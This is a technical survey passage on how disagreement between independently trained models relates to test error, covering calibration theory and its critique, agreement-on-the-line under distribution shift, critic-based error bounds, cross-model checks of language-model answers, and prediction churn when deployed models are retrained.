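With $K$ classes, each input has $K$ vote shares. Seventy runs out of a hundred might call an image a cat, twenty a dog and ten a frog. The strictest approach would be to check each class separately, so that among the images with a 20% vote for dog, 20% are dogs, and so on for every class and every vote share. Jiang and colleagues show that a weaker condition, class-aggregated calibration, is enough. It pools the classes. Collect every pair of an input and a class in which the class received a vote share of $q$. The votes are calibrated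 in this sense if, for every $q$, a share $q$ of the pairs contains the correct class:

$$\frac{\sum_{k} \Pr[Y=k,\ v_k(X)=q]}{\sum_{k}\Pr[v_k(X)=q]} = q,$$

where $v_k(X)$ is the vote share of class $k$. Too many votes for dogs can then make up for too few votes for cats. In their experiments, the calibration curves for single classes were uneven, while the pooled curve was close to the ideal.

For votes that aren't perfectly calibrated, they define the class-aggregated calibration error. It takes the absolute difference between the two sides of this equation at each $q$, weights it by the number of pairs per input with that vote share, and adds up the results. They prove that

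$$\big|\,\text{expected disagreement} - \text{expected test error}\,\big| \;\le\; \text{class-aggregated calibration error}.$$

In the overconfident example, each input contributes one pair with a vote share of 0.8 and one with a vote share of 0.2. Of the pairs with the higher share, 60% are correct, and of those with the lower share, 40% are. Each vote share differs from the fraction correct by 0.2, so the calibration error is 0.4, although the gap between disagreement and test error is only 0.12.

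The bound is also loose in practice. The researchers measured it on CIFAR-10 by training 100 ResNets for each condition and grouping the vote shares into ten ranges.

| What differed between the runs | Gap between error and disagreement | Class-aggregated calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Data and starting weights | 0.012 | 0.044 |
| Data only | 0.013 | 0.049 |
| Starting weights only | 0.030 | 0.098 |
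| Data order only | 0.033 | 0.101 |

The calibration error is three to four times the gap, but it is larger where the gap is larger, which fits the theory. On CIFAR-100, the runs that differed only in starting weights had a gap of 0.087 and a calibration error of 0.38.

The expected disagreement rate can also equal the test error when a recipe's votes are not calibrated, so a match between the two does not prove calibration. Suppose there are two classes, and class 0 gets 10% of the votes on each input in one half of the data and 20% on each input in the other half. The expected disagreement rate is the average of 0.18 and 0.32, or 0.25. If class 0 is the correct label for 25% of the inputs in the first half and none in the second, the votes are badly calibrated, but the error is the average of 0.30 and 0.20, also 0.25.

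The theorem concerns the average over all pairs of runs, yet a single pair gave a good estimate in most of the experiments. This is because the disagreement rate varies little from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of about two percentage points. Calibration can't explain why one pair is enough, since two runs can only give vote shares of 0, 50% or 100%, and the calibration error of such pairs on CIFAR-10 was above 0.4. Jiang and colleagues only partly explain the low variation. They prove a limit on it by assuming that no pair's disagreement rate exceeds a fixed fraction of the sum of its two test errors. At a test error of 33.6% and a fraction of 0.55, this limit still allows a standard deviation of about 15 points.

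Averaging the disagreement over more pairs improves the estimate of test error. For CIFAR-10 runs that differed in their starting weights, the disagreement of one pair differed from the test error by an average of 11% of that error, and the mean of four pairs differed by 3.4%.

### Kirsch and Gal's critique

The theorem derives the equality from the calibration of the votes, which is itself unexplained. Kirsch and Gal (2022) argue in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that the two facts are so similar that the theorem explains little, and that it can't support the practical use that makes the equality attractive.

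They start by rewriting both rates. Let $S$ be the vote share of the correct label, and let $T$ be the vote share of the label that a randomly chosen run predicts. A run is right with probability $S$, and a second run agrees with the first with probability $T$, so

$$\text{expected test error} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[S], \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = 1 - \mathbb{E}[T].$$

In this notation, class-aggregated calibration means that $S$ and $T$ have the same distribution. They therefore have the same average, which gives the equality. In the calibrated example with $q=0.8$, $S$ and $T$ each equal 0.8 with probability 0.8 and 0.2 with probability 0.2, so both averages are 0.68, and the disagreement rate and the test error are both 0.32.

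The quantity $1-\mathbb{E}[T]$ is the error that one would predict by taking the vote shares at face value. Kirsch and Gal therefore call the expected disagreement rate the "predicted error" of the model as a whole. The theorem then amounts to the statement that a model with accurate confidence correctly predicts its own error rate. This is true of any classifier that outputs probabilities, including a single network whose label one draws at random from its own probabilities, as Jiang and colleagues also remark. So the theorem can't tell us what it is about retraining with a new seed that produces calibrated votes. (The shorter derivation also shows that the calibration error can never exceed 2, whereas the original paper gave the number of classes as the limit.)

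Their second objection is that the method is circular. Trusting the disagreement rate as an estimate of the error on a new dataset requires knowing that the votes are calibrated on that dataset. Checking this takes labels, and anyone who has them can measure the test error directly. One could instead assume that calibration carries over from data where someone has checked it, so Kirsch and Gal tested how stable calibration is.

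They trained 25 wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 and computed the calibration error on the test images with the least disagreement, then on larger and larger sets that included images with more disagreement. All three of their calibration measures got worse as the set grew. They got the same result on ImageNet, and calibration was worse overall on images from a different source. The guarantee is therefore weakest on the inputs where people most want an error estimate. Some of this deterioration is expected, because there is little room for miscalibration on images where almost all runs agree and are right.

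The actual gap between test error and disagreement, by contrast, grew at first and then leveled off, while the test error kept rising almost linearly with the disagreement rate. This supports the observation that error and disagreement are equal, at least up to a constant difference, but it counts against calibration as the explanation. The calibration error is only an upper limit on the gap, so it can keep growing while the gap stays the same.

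Jiang and colleagues accept the charge of circularity. In the published version of their paper, they acknowledge that verifying calibration would require labeled test data, which would "defeat the purpose" of estimating the error without labels. According to Kirsch and Gal, Jiang and colleagues added this caveat after reading a preprint of the critique. Jiang and colleagues also say they can't characterize when to expect good calibration, though they suggest that it may be possible to assume it on data like the training data.

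The ImageNet figures of Bhojanapalli and colleagues are evidence against that suggestion. Error and disagreement differed by 8.8 percentage points on ordinary test images, so by the theorem, the votes must have had a calibration error of at least 0.088. The equality is still useful for comparing similar training recipes on one familiar kind of data, where the experiments directly support it. For a new dataset, one has to check it on some labeled examples first.

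### Why the votes might be calibrated

One possible explanation is that a network that fits every training label behaves as if it drew its answers at random from the distribution of labels. Nakkiran and Bansal relabeled CIFAR-10 images as animals or objects, then labeled a random 30% of the training cats as objects. A network that fit all of these labels called roughly 30% of the test cats objects, even though the best strategy would have been to call every cat an animal. It treated the other animals mostly as before.

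Suppose that 30% of the cats in the test set are also mislabeled as "object". Networks that always answer "animal" for cats would have an error of 30% on them and never disagree, so they would violate the equality. Networks that answer "object" at random 30% of the time would satisfy it, because their error and their disagreement would both be $2 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 = 42\%$. This might help explain the ImageNet result, since a 50-layer ResNet usually fails to fit many ImageNet training labels.

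Nakkiran and Bansal proved the match for one simple method, the nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives each input the label of the most similar training example. Two such classifiers with separate training sets disagree when the input's nearest neighbors in the two sets have different labels. A test error occurs when the label of one nearest neighbor differs from that of the input itself. If a pair of neighbors is statistically like a pair made up of a neighbor and the input, disagreement and test error are equal.

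This proof doesn't extend to runs that share training data. Two nearest-neighbor classifiers with the same training set are identical, so they never disagree, whatever their test error. When neural networks share training data, the randomness of training must somehow have the effect that fresh data has in the proof. Nakkiran and Bansal noticed that it could in some of their other experiments, but didn't explain how.

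Jiang, Baek and Kolter, who helped prove the calibration theorem, later looked for an explanation that doesn't assume calibration, which they call a strong assumption. Their paper *On the Joint Interaction of Models, Data, and Features* (2023) starts from the features that networks learn. They trained 20 ResNets on CIFAR-10, extracted the 50 main directions of variation in each network's last hidden layer, and treated strongly correlated directions in different networks as the same feature. A few features appeared in many images, and many others appeared in only a few. The more images a feature appeared in, the more networks learned it. The networks tended to make less confident predictions on images with many features, which is the opposite of what Allen-Zhu and Li's multi-view theory implies.

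They built a simplified two-class model from these observations. Some images contain a few common features and others contain many rare ones, and each network learns a limited number of features, mostly common ones. A network labels an image correctly if it has learned at least one of the image's features, and otherwise guesses. In simulations, disagreement stayed close to the error as long as the ratio of rare to common features stayed fixed.

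But the model also has to assume how often two networks make the same guess when neither recognizes anything in the image. The researchers set this to 90% for networks that share any feature. With their default settings, the formulas give an error of about 15.5% and a disagreement rate of about 11.7%. If the guesses were independent, the disagreement rate would be about 20%. So the closeness of the two rates depends heavily on the 90% figure, which the theory doesn't derive.

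Jiang, Baek and Kolter also tested two predictions on real networks. Merging the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two, three or five larger ones should not change the distribution of features, and the gap between error and disagreement did stay at 4–5 percentage points. Sorting the images into five groups by how blue they are, and training and testing within each group, should change the distribution. The gap in this experiment ranged from 5 to 10 points, so they conclude that votes can be miscalibrated even on familiar data. But the networks in these groups also made more errors. The disagreement rate was 75–79% of the test error in the first experiment and 76–85% in the second, so the larger gaps are weaker evidence than they appear that sorting by color breaks the equality.

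Another approach uses the decomposition of ensemble error into average error minus diversity. Represent each label as a list with 1 for the chosen class and 0 for the others. The squared distance between two different labels is then 2, so the average squared error of the runs is twice their test error, and their diversity, also called variance, is exactly the disagreement rate. For a very large number of runs,

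$$\underbrace{\text{squared error of the vote shares}}_{\text{squared bias}} = 2 \times \text{test error} - \text{disagreement rate}.$$

If the disagreement rate equals the test error, half of the runs' squared error is squared bias, which comes from mistakes they have in common, and the other half is variance, which comes from their differences.

Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023), in *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off*, found a similar balance on individual images, using the networks' full probabilities instead of their labels. In large networks, squared bias and variance were approximately equal on each correctly classified image, but squared bias was larger on misclassified images. The balance was much weaker in very small networks. One of their two theoretical explanations again assumes calibration. The other is based on neural collapse, in which a trained network gives all examples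 of a class nearly the same representation in its last hidden layer. This second explanation predicts the balance only approximately.

More recent theory shows that good training doesn't have to produce the equality at all. Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, study models that predict numbers and measure disagreement by the expected squared difference between two predictions. A network of twice the size can always represent the average of two networks. If both are nearly the best possible for their size $n$, their disagreement is therefore at most about

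$$4\,(R_n - R_{2n}),$$

where $R_n$ is the lowest squared error that a network of size $n$ can reach. If doubling the size would reduce the error only from 0.200 to 0.199, the disagreement is at most 0.004, about a fiftieth of the error. The proof assumes that training finds nearly the best network of a given size, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

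## Does disagreement still reveal error on unfamiliar data?

A self-driving car will encounter darkness, rain and unusual traffic that its training images didn't cover, and labeling images from every such setting is slow and expensive. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers may then need to estimate one model's accuracy on several unlabeled datasets, or rank several models on one. Disagreement seems suited to both tasks because it can be measured without labels. But disagreement equals test error only if the networks' votes are well calibrated or their errors happen to cancel out, and neither condition is guaranteed to hold under a distribution shift.

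### Photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches

Jiang and colleagues tested whether disagreement still equals test error under distribution shift, using PACS, a dataset of images in four styles. For each style, they trained five pairs of 50-layer ResNets and tested them on all four styles. The two networks in a pair had the same training images but different starting weights, data order and augmentation. Some pairs started from random weights. Others started from weights pretrained on ImageNet, so their starting weights differed only in the last layer.

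The table shows the results for the pretrained networks. Each cell gives the test error, then the disagreement rate.

| Trained on | Tested on photos | Tested on art | Tested on cartoons | Tested on sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photos | 2.5% / 3.2% | 33.2% / 26.5% | 67.2% / 21.0% | 71.8% / 25.0% |
| Art | 5.1% / 5.9% | 5.2% / 6.9% | 32.3% / 25.2% | 38.7% / 36.4% |
| Cartoons | 13.6% / 13.3% | 25.6% / 25.3% | 3.0% / 3.8% | 26.7% / 24.0% |
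| Sketches | 52.0% / 29.1% | 51.9% / 41.4% | 30.6% / 25.6% | 4.4% / 4.6% |

In nine of the 12 combinations with a change of style, the disagreement rate was between 78% and 116% of the test error, about as close a match as on ordinary test images. The three failures were photos to cartoons, photos to sketches, and sketches to photos.

The networks trained on photos mislabeled 67.2% of the cartoons but disagreed on only 21.0%. Error can exceed disagreement only when both networks give the same wrong label, so they must have done this on at least 46% of the cartoons. Their error on cartoons was more than two and a half times that of cartoon-trained networks on art, even though the cartoon-trained networks disagreed more often, on 25.3% of the art. A developer who relied on disagreement would therefore wrongly expect the photo-trained networks to do better.

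Pretraining often made disagreement more informative about error, even though it starts the two networks out almost identical. Without pretraining, networks trained on cartoons had an error of 69.1% on art and disagreed on 41.9% of it, whereas with pretraining the two rates nearly matched. For networks trained on photos and tested on cartoons, however, pretraining lowered the disagreement rate from 44.3% to 21.0% but the error only from 72.9% to 67.2%, so the gap between the two rates grew from 29 to 46 percentage points.

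### Agreement-on-the-line

A more reliable method measures how much agreement falls from familiar to unfamiliar data, instead of treating the disagreement rate as the error. It builds on a 2021 finding called accuracy-on-the-line: when many models' accuracy on familiar data is plotted against their accuracy on unfamiliar data, the points often lie close to a straight line. A developer could use this line to predict a model's accuracy on the unfamiliar data, but drawing it requires labels for that data.

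Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that agreement can replace those labels. They compared hundreds of networks on more than 20 kinds of shifted data. Whenever the accuracies fell on a line, the agreement rates of pairs of networks did too, and the two lines had nearly the same slope and intercept:

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{familiar}}) + b,$$
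$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_{\text{new}}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{agreement}_{\text{familiar}}) + b.$$

The agreement rate is one minus the disagreement rate. The probit function, $\Phi^{-1}$, converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations. For example, it converts 50% to 0, 84.1% to 1 and 97.7% to 2. The points fit a line better on this scale.

On satellite images from later years and other regions, the slope was 0.952 for accuracy and 0.954 for agreement, and the intercepts were −0.163 and −0.121. The slopes differed by a statistically significant amount in only one of six comparisons with a strong linear trend.

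The calibration theorem can't explain this pattern, because it concerns independent runs of one recipe. Here the pairs could have different architectures, or even be checkpoints from a single run, and their agreement rates often differed from their accuracies. To estimate accuracy on new data, one proceeds as follows:

1. Collect several networks, some labeled familiar data and some unlabeled new data.
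2. Measure each network's accuracy on the familiar data.
3. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on the familiar data and on the new data.
4. Convert the agreement rates with the probit function, plot one point per pair and fit a line. If the points aren't close to the line, stop.
5. Apply the line's slope and intercept to each network's familiar accuracy, and convert the result back into a percentage.

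Suppose that three networks, A, B and C, have these agreement rates, with the probit values in brackets:

| Pair | Agreement on familiar data | Agreement on new data |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 88.5% (1.20) | 77.6% (0.76) |
| A and C | 91.9% (1.40) | 82.1% (0.92) |
| B and C | 94.5% (1.60) | 86.0% (1.08) |

Each rise of 0.20 on familiar data goes with a rise of 0.16 on new data, so the slope is 0.8, and the intercept is −0.2. If network C is 90% accurate on familiar data, its probit value is 1.28. The line then gives $0.8 \times 1.28 - 0.2 = 0.82$ on new data, or an accuracy of about 79%. Treating the agreement between B and C as their accuracy would have given 86%. The line method avoids this overestimate because B and C also agree more often than they are right on familiar data, where the gap can be measured using the labels.

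A refined version also uses the agreement of each particular pair on the new data. Writing $z$ for a probit value and a bar for the average over the two networks in a pair, it assumes that

$$\bar z(\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}}) = z(\text{agreement}_{\text{new}}) + a\,\big[\bar z(\text{accuracy}_{\text{familiar}}) - z(\text{agreement}_{\text{familiar}})\big].$$

Each pair gives one equation with two unknown accuracies. At least three networks are needed to solve for all of them.

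Baek and colleagues compared this version with other methods, including one that uses a single network's confidence. That method sets a confidence threshold so that the share of familiar examples above it equals the network's accuracy, then counts the new examples above it. The table shows each method's average error in percentage points.

| New data | Line method | Confidence threshold | Agreement taken as accuracy |
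|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected CIFAR-10 images | 1.1 | 1.2 | 6.0 |
| Newly collected ImageNet images | 2.1 | 1.1 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images, other years and regions | 1.3 | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Cell images, other experimental batches | 0.3 | 3.0 | 8.7 |
| Tissue images, other hospitals | 5.5 | 11.9 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife cameras, other locations | 5.0 | 12.1 | 7.4 |

The method did worst in the last two rows, where the accuracies didn't fall on a clear line. A developer could have predicted this without labels, because the agreement rates didn't fall on a clear line either. For the tissue images, a line accounted for only 26% of the variation in accuracy and 23% of the variation in agreement.

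The method doesn't always require training many networks. With only checkpoints from one training run, its accuracy estimates were off by an average of 2.2 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 3.6 points on the new ImageNet images.

Baek and colleagues found matching lines only for neural networks. With other kinds of classifier, such as random forests, agreement often fell on a line too, but with a different slope and intercept from the line for accuracy. *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions* (2023) only partly explains the match. It derives equal slopes in a simplified model under certain conditions, but the intercepts can still differ. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that even accuracies on familiar and unfamiliar data do not always fall on a line. This can happen when linear classifiers rely on irrelevant features and the new data shift those features in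 a harmful direction.

### Fine-tuned models need a random last layer

Networks trained from scratch with different seeds usually differ enough for the line method to work. Fine-tuned copies of one large pretrained model may not, because brief fine-tuning leaves them much alike. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) examines which source of variation is enough. The researchers fine-tuned copies of the image model CLIP and the language models GPT-2 and OPT, varying either the random starting weights of a new last layer, the order of the data, or which 10% of the data each copy was trained on.

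Only the random last layer reliably produced matching lines. The table gives the average error of the estimates as a percentage of the true score.

| New data | Random last layer | Data order | Data subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 images | 14.6% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| Questions about Amazon reviews | 6.3% | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| Questions about Reddit posts | 3.5% | 9.6% | 13.9% |
| Sentence pairs from another source | 11.7% | 15.4% | 15.5% |

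Networks that differed only in their training data agreed too often on the new inputs. Their agreement rates on new and familiar data still fell on a line, but the line was too close to the diagonal, as if the new data were hardly more difficult. A straight line is therefore not enough to show that an estimate is trustworthy.

The paper doesn't explain why the last layer matters so much. When the rest of the model is frozen, a plausible reason is that gradient steps change the last layer only in directions that the training examples use. In other directions the layer keeps its random starting weights, which can affect predictions on new inputs that use those directions.

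Combining different pretrained models also worked for language tasks. Fine-tuned GPT, OPT and Llama models fell on the same line, although they were pretrained on different text. The method failed for models without fine-tuning.

### When networks share a mistake

How well these methods work depends heavily on the kind of shift. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten ways of predicting performance without labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 shifted datasets. The benchmark scored each method on how well it ranked the models, from 1 for a perfect ranking to −1 for a reversed one. Agreement-on-the-line scored above 0.7 on 20 datasets, more than any other method. It reached 0.991 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 0.909 on PACS, but −0.637 on the tissue images from other hospitals, where it tended to rank worse models above better ones.

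Agreement-on-the-line also did badly on three datasets built around a misleading correlation. In one of them, CelebA, the task is to decide whether a person in a photograph has blond hair. Most blond people in the training images are women, so networks learn to use signs of gender as evidence of hair color. Yu and colleagues tested the networks on blond men, whom these networks tend to label "not blond" with high confidence. Agreement-on-the-line scored 0.162 on this test.

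Retraining with another seed doesn't remove a misleading correlation from the data, so separate runs can learn the same shortcut. If two networks mislabel the same 80 of 100 blond men and get the other 20 right, they agree on every image but have an accuracy of 20%. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) also explains that when models rely on the same misleading feature, their errors are no longer independent and their agreement rises.

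Yu and colleagues found further evidence that the problem comes from the correlation and not simply from the focus on one subgroup. When they tested each of the seven PACS classes separately, the method scored between 0.677 and 0.916.

Methods that use a single network don't require training others, but they can also fail on unfamiliar data. Deng and colleagues recommend combining a network's confidence with how evenly it spreads its predictions over the classes. Another measure, which compares the predicted classes with those in the familiar data, scored 0.796 on the tissue images, where agreement failed, but −0.922 on CelebA.

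### Training a critic to disagree

One can train a second classifier to disagree with a network as much as the familiar data allow, instead of waiting for two runs to differ. *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy* (Rosenfeld and Garg, 2023) uses such a classifier, called a critic, to put an upper limit on the network's error.

They define the disagreement discrepancy between two classifiers as their disagreement rate on the new data minus their disagreement rate on the familiar data:

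$$\Delta(h,h') = \text{dis}_{\text{new}}(h,h') - \text{dis}_{\text{familiar}}(h,h').$$

A network's test error is its disagreement rate with the correct labels. If $y^*$ is the function that gives every input its correct label, then

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}}(h) = \text{error}_{\text{familiar}}(h) + \Delta(h,y^*).$$

The last term is unknown because it depends on the correct labels for the new data. Rosenfeld and Garg replace $y^*$ with a critic trained to agree with the network on familiar inputs and disagree with it on new ones. The critic is a linear classifier whose inputs are either the features in the network's last hidden layer or the network's raw class scores.

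The method assumes that the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the correct labels. In other words, if the network is badly wrong on the new data, some simple classifier must be able to differ from it there at least as much, while still mostly agreeing with it on the familiar data. Given this assumption, the following bound holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\text{error}_{\text{new}}(h) \le \text{error}_{\text{familiar}}(h) + \Delta(h,h') + \sqrt{\frac{(n_{\text{f}} + 4n_{\text{n}})\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_{\text{f}}\,n_{\text{n}}}}.$$

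The error and the discrepancy on the right are measured on samples of $n_{\text{f}}$ familiar and $n_{\text{n}}$ new examples, and the last term accounts for sampling variation. Suppose a network has an error of 5% on familiar data, and its critic disagrees with it on 3% of familiar examples and 38% of new ones, a discrepancy of 35 points. With 10,000 examples of each kind and $\delta = 0.01$, the sampling term is about 3.4 points, so the error on the new data is at most about 43%.

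The critic only has to show that very different answers would also fit the familiar data, so it doesn't need to find the correct labels. This helps with mistakes that two runs share, because a critic can still predict a different label when both runs agree on a wrong one.

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 collections of image datasets. For ordinary networks, the bound held in all cases when the critic used the features and in 98.9% when it used the class scores. Four methods that directly estimate the error usually gave values that were too low, matching or exceeding the true error in only 12–30% of cases. But the bounds were less precise. They differed from the true error by an average of 28 points with features and 15 with class scores, compared with about 7 for the best estimates.

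The assumption can't be checked on new data without labels, and domain-adversarial training makes it less likely to hold. This method trains a network to represent familiar and new inputs similarly, so a critic can't easily agree with the network on familiar inputs and disagree on new ones, even if the network's predictions on the new inputs are wrong. The bound based on class scores held in only 75% of cases for networks trained this way.

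### Using one language model to check another

Recent work uses disagreement between language models to find individual wrong answers. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) have one model answer a question and then measure how improbable the answer is under a second model, the verifier. For example, when asked what year the United States entered the Second World War, Llama-3-8B answered 1942 with high confidence. The verifier, Qwen2.5-7B, gave "1942" a low probability, which correctly suggested an error.

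A language model reads and writes text in small pieces called tokens. If the answer has $T$ tokens and the verifier assigns probability $p_t$ to token $t$, given the question and the earlier tokens, the surprise is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right).$$

If the verifier assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 to the tokens of a two-token answer, its perplexity is 10. Perplexity would be 1 if it assigned every token a probability of 1. Gorbett and Jana also measure the verifier's uncertainty, the average entropy of its predictions across the positions in the answer. Both measures need only one pass through the verifier, which doesn't generate its own answer.

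This differs from comparing two seeds because the two models usually come from different developers and have different architectures and training data. It also gives a graded score for one answer rather than a disagreement rate over a whole dataset, so it can identify answers to check but doesn't directly estimate accuracy.

The researchers tested seven models with 270 million to 8 billion weights. They used MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), TriviaQA (trivia questions, with or without a passage containing the answer) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). They scored each method by the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing scores 0.5.

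On MMLU, the verifier's surprise scored 0.73 on average, compared with 0.59 for the answering model's own entropy, and did better in 12 of 15 pairings. On GSM8K, surprise scored 0.62 and entropy 0.58. But on TriviaQA without passages, the answering model's entropy scored slightly higher, at 0.78 to 0.75.

The next table covers pairs of models whose accuracies differed by more than five points. The last row uses ordinary disagreement, meaning whether the verifier's own answer to the question differs from the other model's.

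| Signal | MMLU | TriviaQA with passage | TriviaQA without passage | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's surprise | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Verifier's uncertainty | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
| Different answers | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

Ordinary disagreement was the best of the three on every test, and by a wide margin on mathematics. The other two take far less computation, because they require reading the first solution rather than writing out a second.

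The verifier doesn't always have to be the stronger model. On MMLU, the accuracy difference between the two models had no clear effect, and some of the best results came from similar-sized models from different families. On TriviaQA with passages, stronger verifiers did help, probably because a verifier can't detect an error caused by missing knowledge if it lacks that knowledge too.

The same limit applies to language models as to image classifiers. When Qwen2.5-7B checked TriviaQA answers from Mistral-7B, a model of almost equal accuracy, its surprise at the answers scored 0.42, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own entropy scored 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to verifiers that share the answering model's gaps in knowledge. These failures could become more common, since *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) reports that larger and newer models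 agree with each other more. However, that study compares models with human readers and doesn't measure factual errors.

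## What happens to individual predictions when a deployed model is retrained?

Developers keep collecting data and improving a model after deploying it, and they periodically replace it with a new version. Retraining with only a new random seed would change some predictions, and real updates also change the training data, the inputs or the architecture. People and software that rely on the old predictions have to adapt to the new ones, including those that are no better.

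Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues (2016), in *Launch and Iterate*, introduced churn as a measure of this problem. A win is an input that the old model got wrong and the new one gets right. A negative flip is the reverse: the old model was right and the new one is wrong. With more than two classes, the new model can also replace one wrong label with another. If $w$, $f$ and $m$ are the shares of inputs with a win, a negative flip and a new wrong label, then

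$$\text{churn} = w + f + m, \qquad \text{change in accuracy} = w - f.$$

An update that raises accuracy by one percentage point must therefore change at least 1% of the predictions, but it can change many more.

### Confirming that an update is an improvement

Suppose a two-class model with a 9% error rate replaces one with a 10% error rate. The old model makes 100 mistakes per 1,000 inputs. In the best case, the new model corrects 10 of them and changes no other predictions, so churn is 1%. In the worst case, it corrects all 100 and makes 90 new mistakes, so churn is 19%.

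Churn also affects how much it costs to check whether the new model is better. Inputs the models agree on can't contribute to a difference in accuracy, so a developer can run both models on a very large unlabeled dataset and pay people to label only a sample of the disagreements. If the new model were no better, each disagreement would be equally likely to be a win or a negative flip. Cormier and colleagues calculate how many wins it takes to reject that hypothesis at the 5% significance level.

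| Labeled disagreements | Wins needed |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9 |
| 100 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 527 |
| 10,000 | 5,083 |

In the best case, every disagreement is a win, so ten labels are enough. In the worst case, only 10 out of 19 are wins, and Cormier and colleagues say almost 1,000 labels are needed. Even that is optimistic, because a sample of 1,000 would contain 526 wins on average and so would pass the test only about half the time. A 95% chance of passing would require about 3,900 labels.

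### Retraining on resampled chemistry data

Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured churn on nine chemistry datasets. The task in each is to predict a yes-or-no property of a molecule or material, such as whether a drug can pass from the blood into the brain. The training sets are small, with 304 to 4,658 examples. For each dataset, the researchers trained a small network ten times, each time on a different bootstrap sample drawn with replacement, and compared all 45 pairs of networks on the same test examples.

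The accuracies of two retrained networks differed by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, depending on the dataset, but the networks gave different labels to 8.0–21.8% of the test examples. On BACE, where the task is to predict whether a molecule blocks a certain enzyme, the networks differed by 1.8 points in accuracy and disagreed on 16.1% of the molecules. If the more accurate network replaced the other, it would correct roughly 90 errors per 1,000 molecules and introduce roughly 71 new ones (negative flips).

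On the three most unbalanced datasets, the changes were concentrated in the rarer class. In one of the two datasets on the blood–brain barrier, 78% of the test molecules can cross the barrier. Retraining changed the predicted label for 5.2% of those molecules and 18.0% of the ones that can't. Churn fell only slightly and unevenly, from 18.2% to 16.1%, as the BACE training set grew from 200 to 968 molecules.

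Bootstrap samples stand in for fresh data. Any two of them share about 40% of the original examples. A company that keeps its old data and adds some more would have a much larger overlap between its old and new training sets, and probably less churn.

### Updates of language models

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips in real updates of open-weight language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, released between December 2023 and April 2025. Each model answered each question once, always choosing the most probable next token, so random sampling caused none of the flips. The table shows the number of negative flips as a share of the questions the old model got right.

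| Benchmark | Qwen2.5 → 3 | Llama-3 → 3.1 | Mistral v0.2 → v0.3 | Qwen2 → 2.5 | Gemma 1.1 → 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic questions) | 29.3% | 29.1% | 28.3% | 27.4% | 24.7% |
| GPQA (hard science questions) | 41.5% | 29.4% | 30.2% | 44.9% | 47.2% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 2.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.2% | 4.9% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 5.2% | 20.0% | 55.2% | 6.1% | 17.7% |
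| HumanEval (programming) | 12.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% | 10.4% | 25.4% |
| MBPP (programming) | 13.5% | 10.1% | 14.0% | 11.7% | 12.9% |

Accuracy rose in all but one of these 30 cases. On MMLU-Pro, for example, Qwen2.5 answered 1,245 of 3,000 questions correctly. Qwen3 got 365 of those wrong but correctly answered about 428 that Qwen2.5 had missed, so accuracy rose by 2.1 points. The most extreme case is Mistral on competition mathematics, where accuracy rose by 1.8 points even though the new version failed on more than half of the problems the old one had solved.

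Lucky guesses explain some of the high rates. The models had to answer the multiple-choice questions without writing out any reasoning, and their accuracy on GPQA was not far above the 25% expected from guessing. If two models guess independently among four options, the second will miss 75% of the questions that the first got right. The programming figures are uncertain because each HumanEval rate is based on only 10 to 17 negative flips. The tests exclude models that reason at length before answering, so current systems may behave differently.

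### How much of the change comes from the seed?

An update can introduce negative flips even if nothing in it makes the model worse at anything. Let $e_x$ be the probability that a run of the old recipe mislabels input $x$, and $e'_x$ the same probability for the new recipe. If the runs are independent, the chance of a negative flip on $x$ is

$$(1-e_x)\,e'_x.$$

If half of all training runs get an input right under both the old and new recipes, that input has a 25% chance of a negative flip, where the old model is right and the new one is wrong. An input that every old run gets right and every new run gets wrong will always flip, and the update is the cause. Comparing a single old model with a single new one isn't enough to tell these cases apart.

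Retraining a model can make some of its correct predictions wrong even if only the random seed changes. In Bhojanapalli and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers, one run was right and a second run wrong on between 2.6% (CIFAR-10) and 11.4% (CIFAR-100) of the images. These percentages are negative flip rates in Sheng and Lu's sense.

The language model versions that Sheng and Lu compare differ in training data, training methods and sometimes architecture, as well as in their random choices, so the table doesn't show how many flips simple retraining would have caused. The chemistry case is clearer because the architecture and recipe stayed fixed, and only the data sample and the seed changed.

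A developer with the resources should first retrain the old recipe with a new seed and measure the churn, meaning how many predictions change. This number should not be subtracted from the update's churn, because the sources of change overlap, and any one of them can produce nearly as much churn as all of them together. It is more informative to train each version several times and compare how often each version is right on each input.

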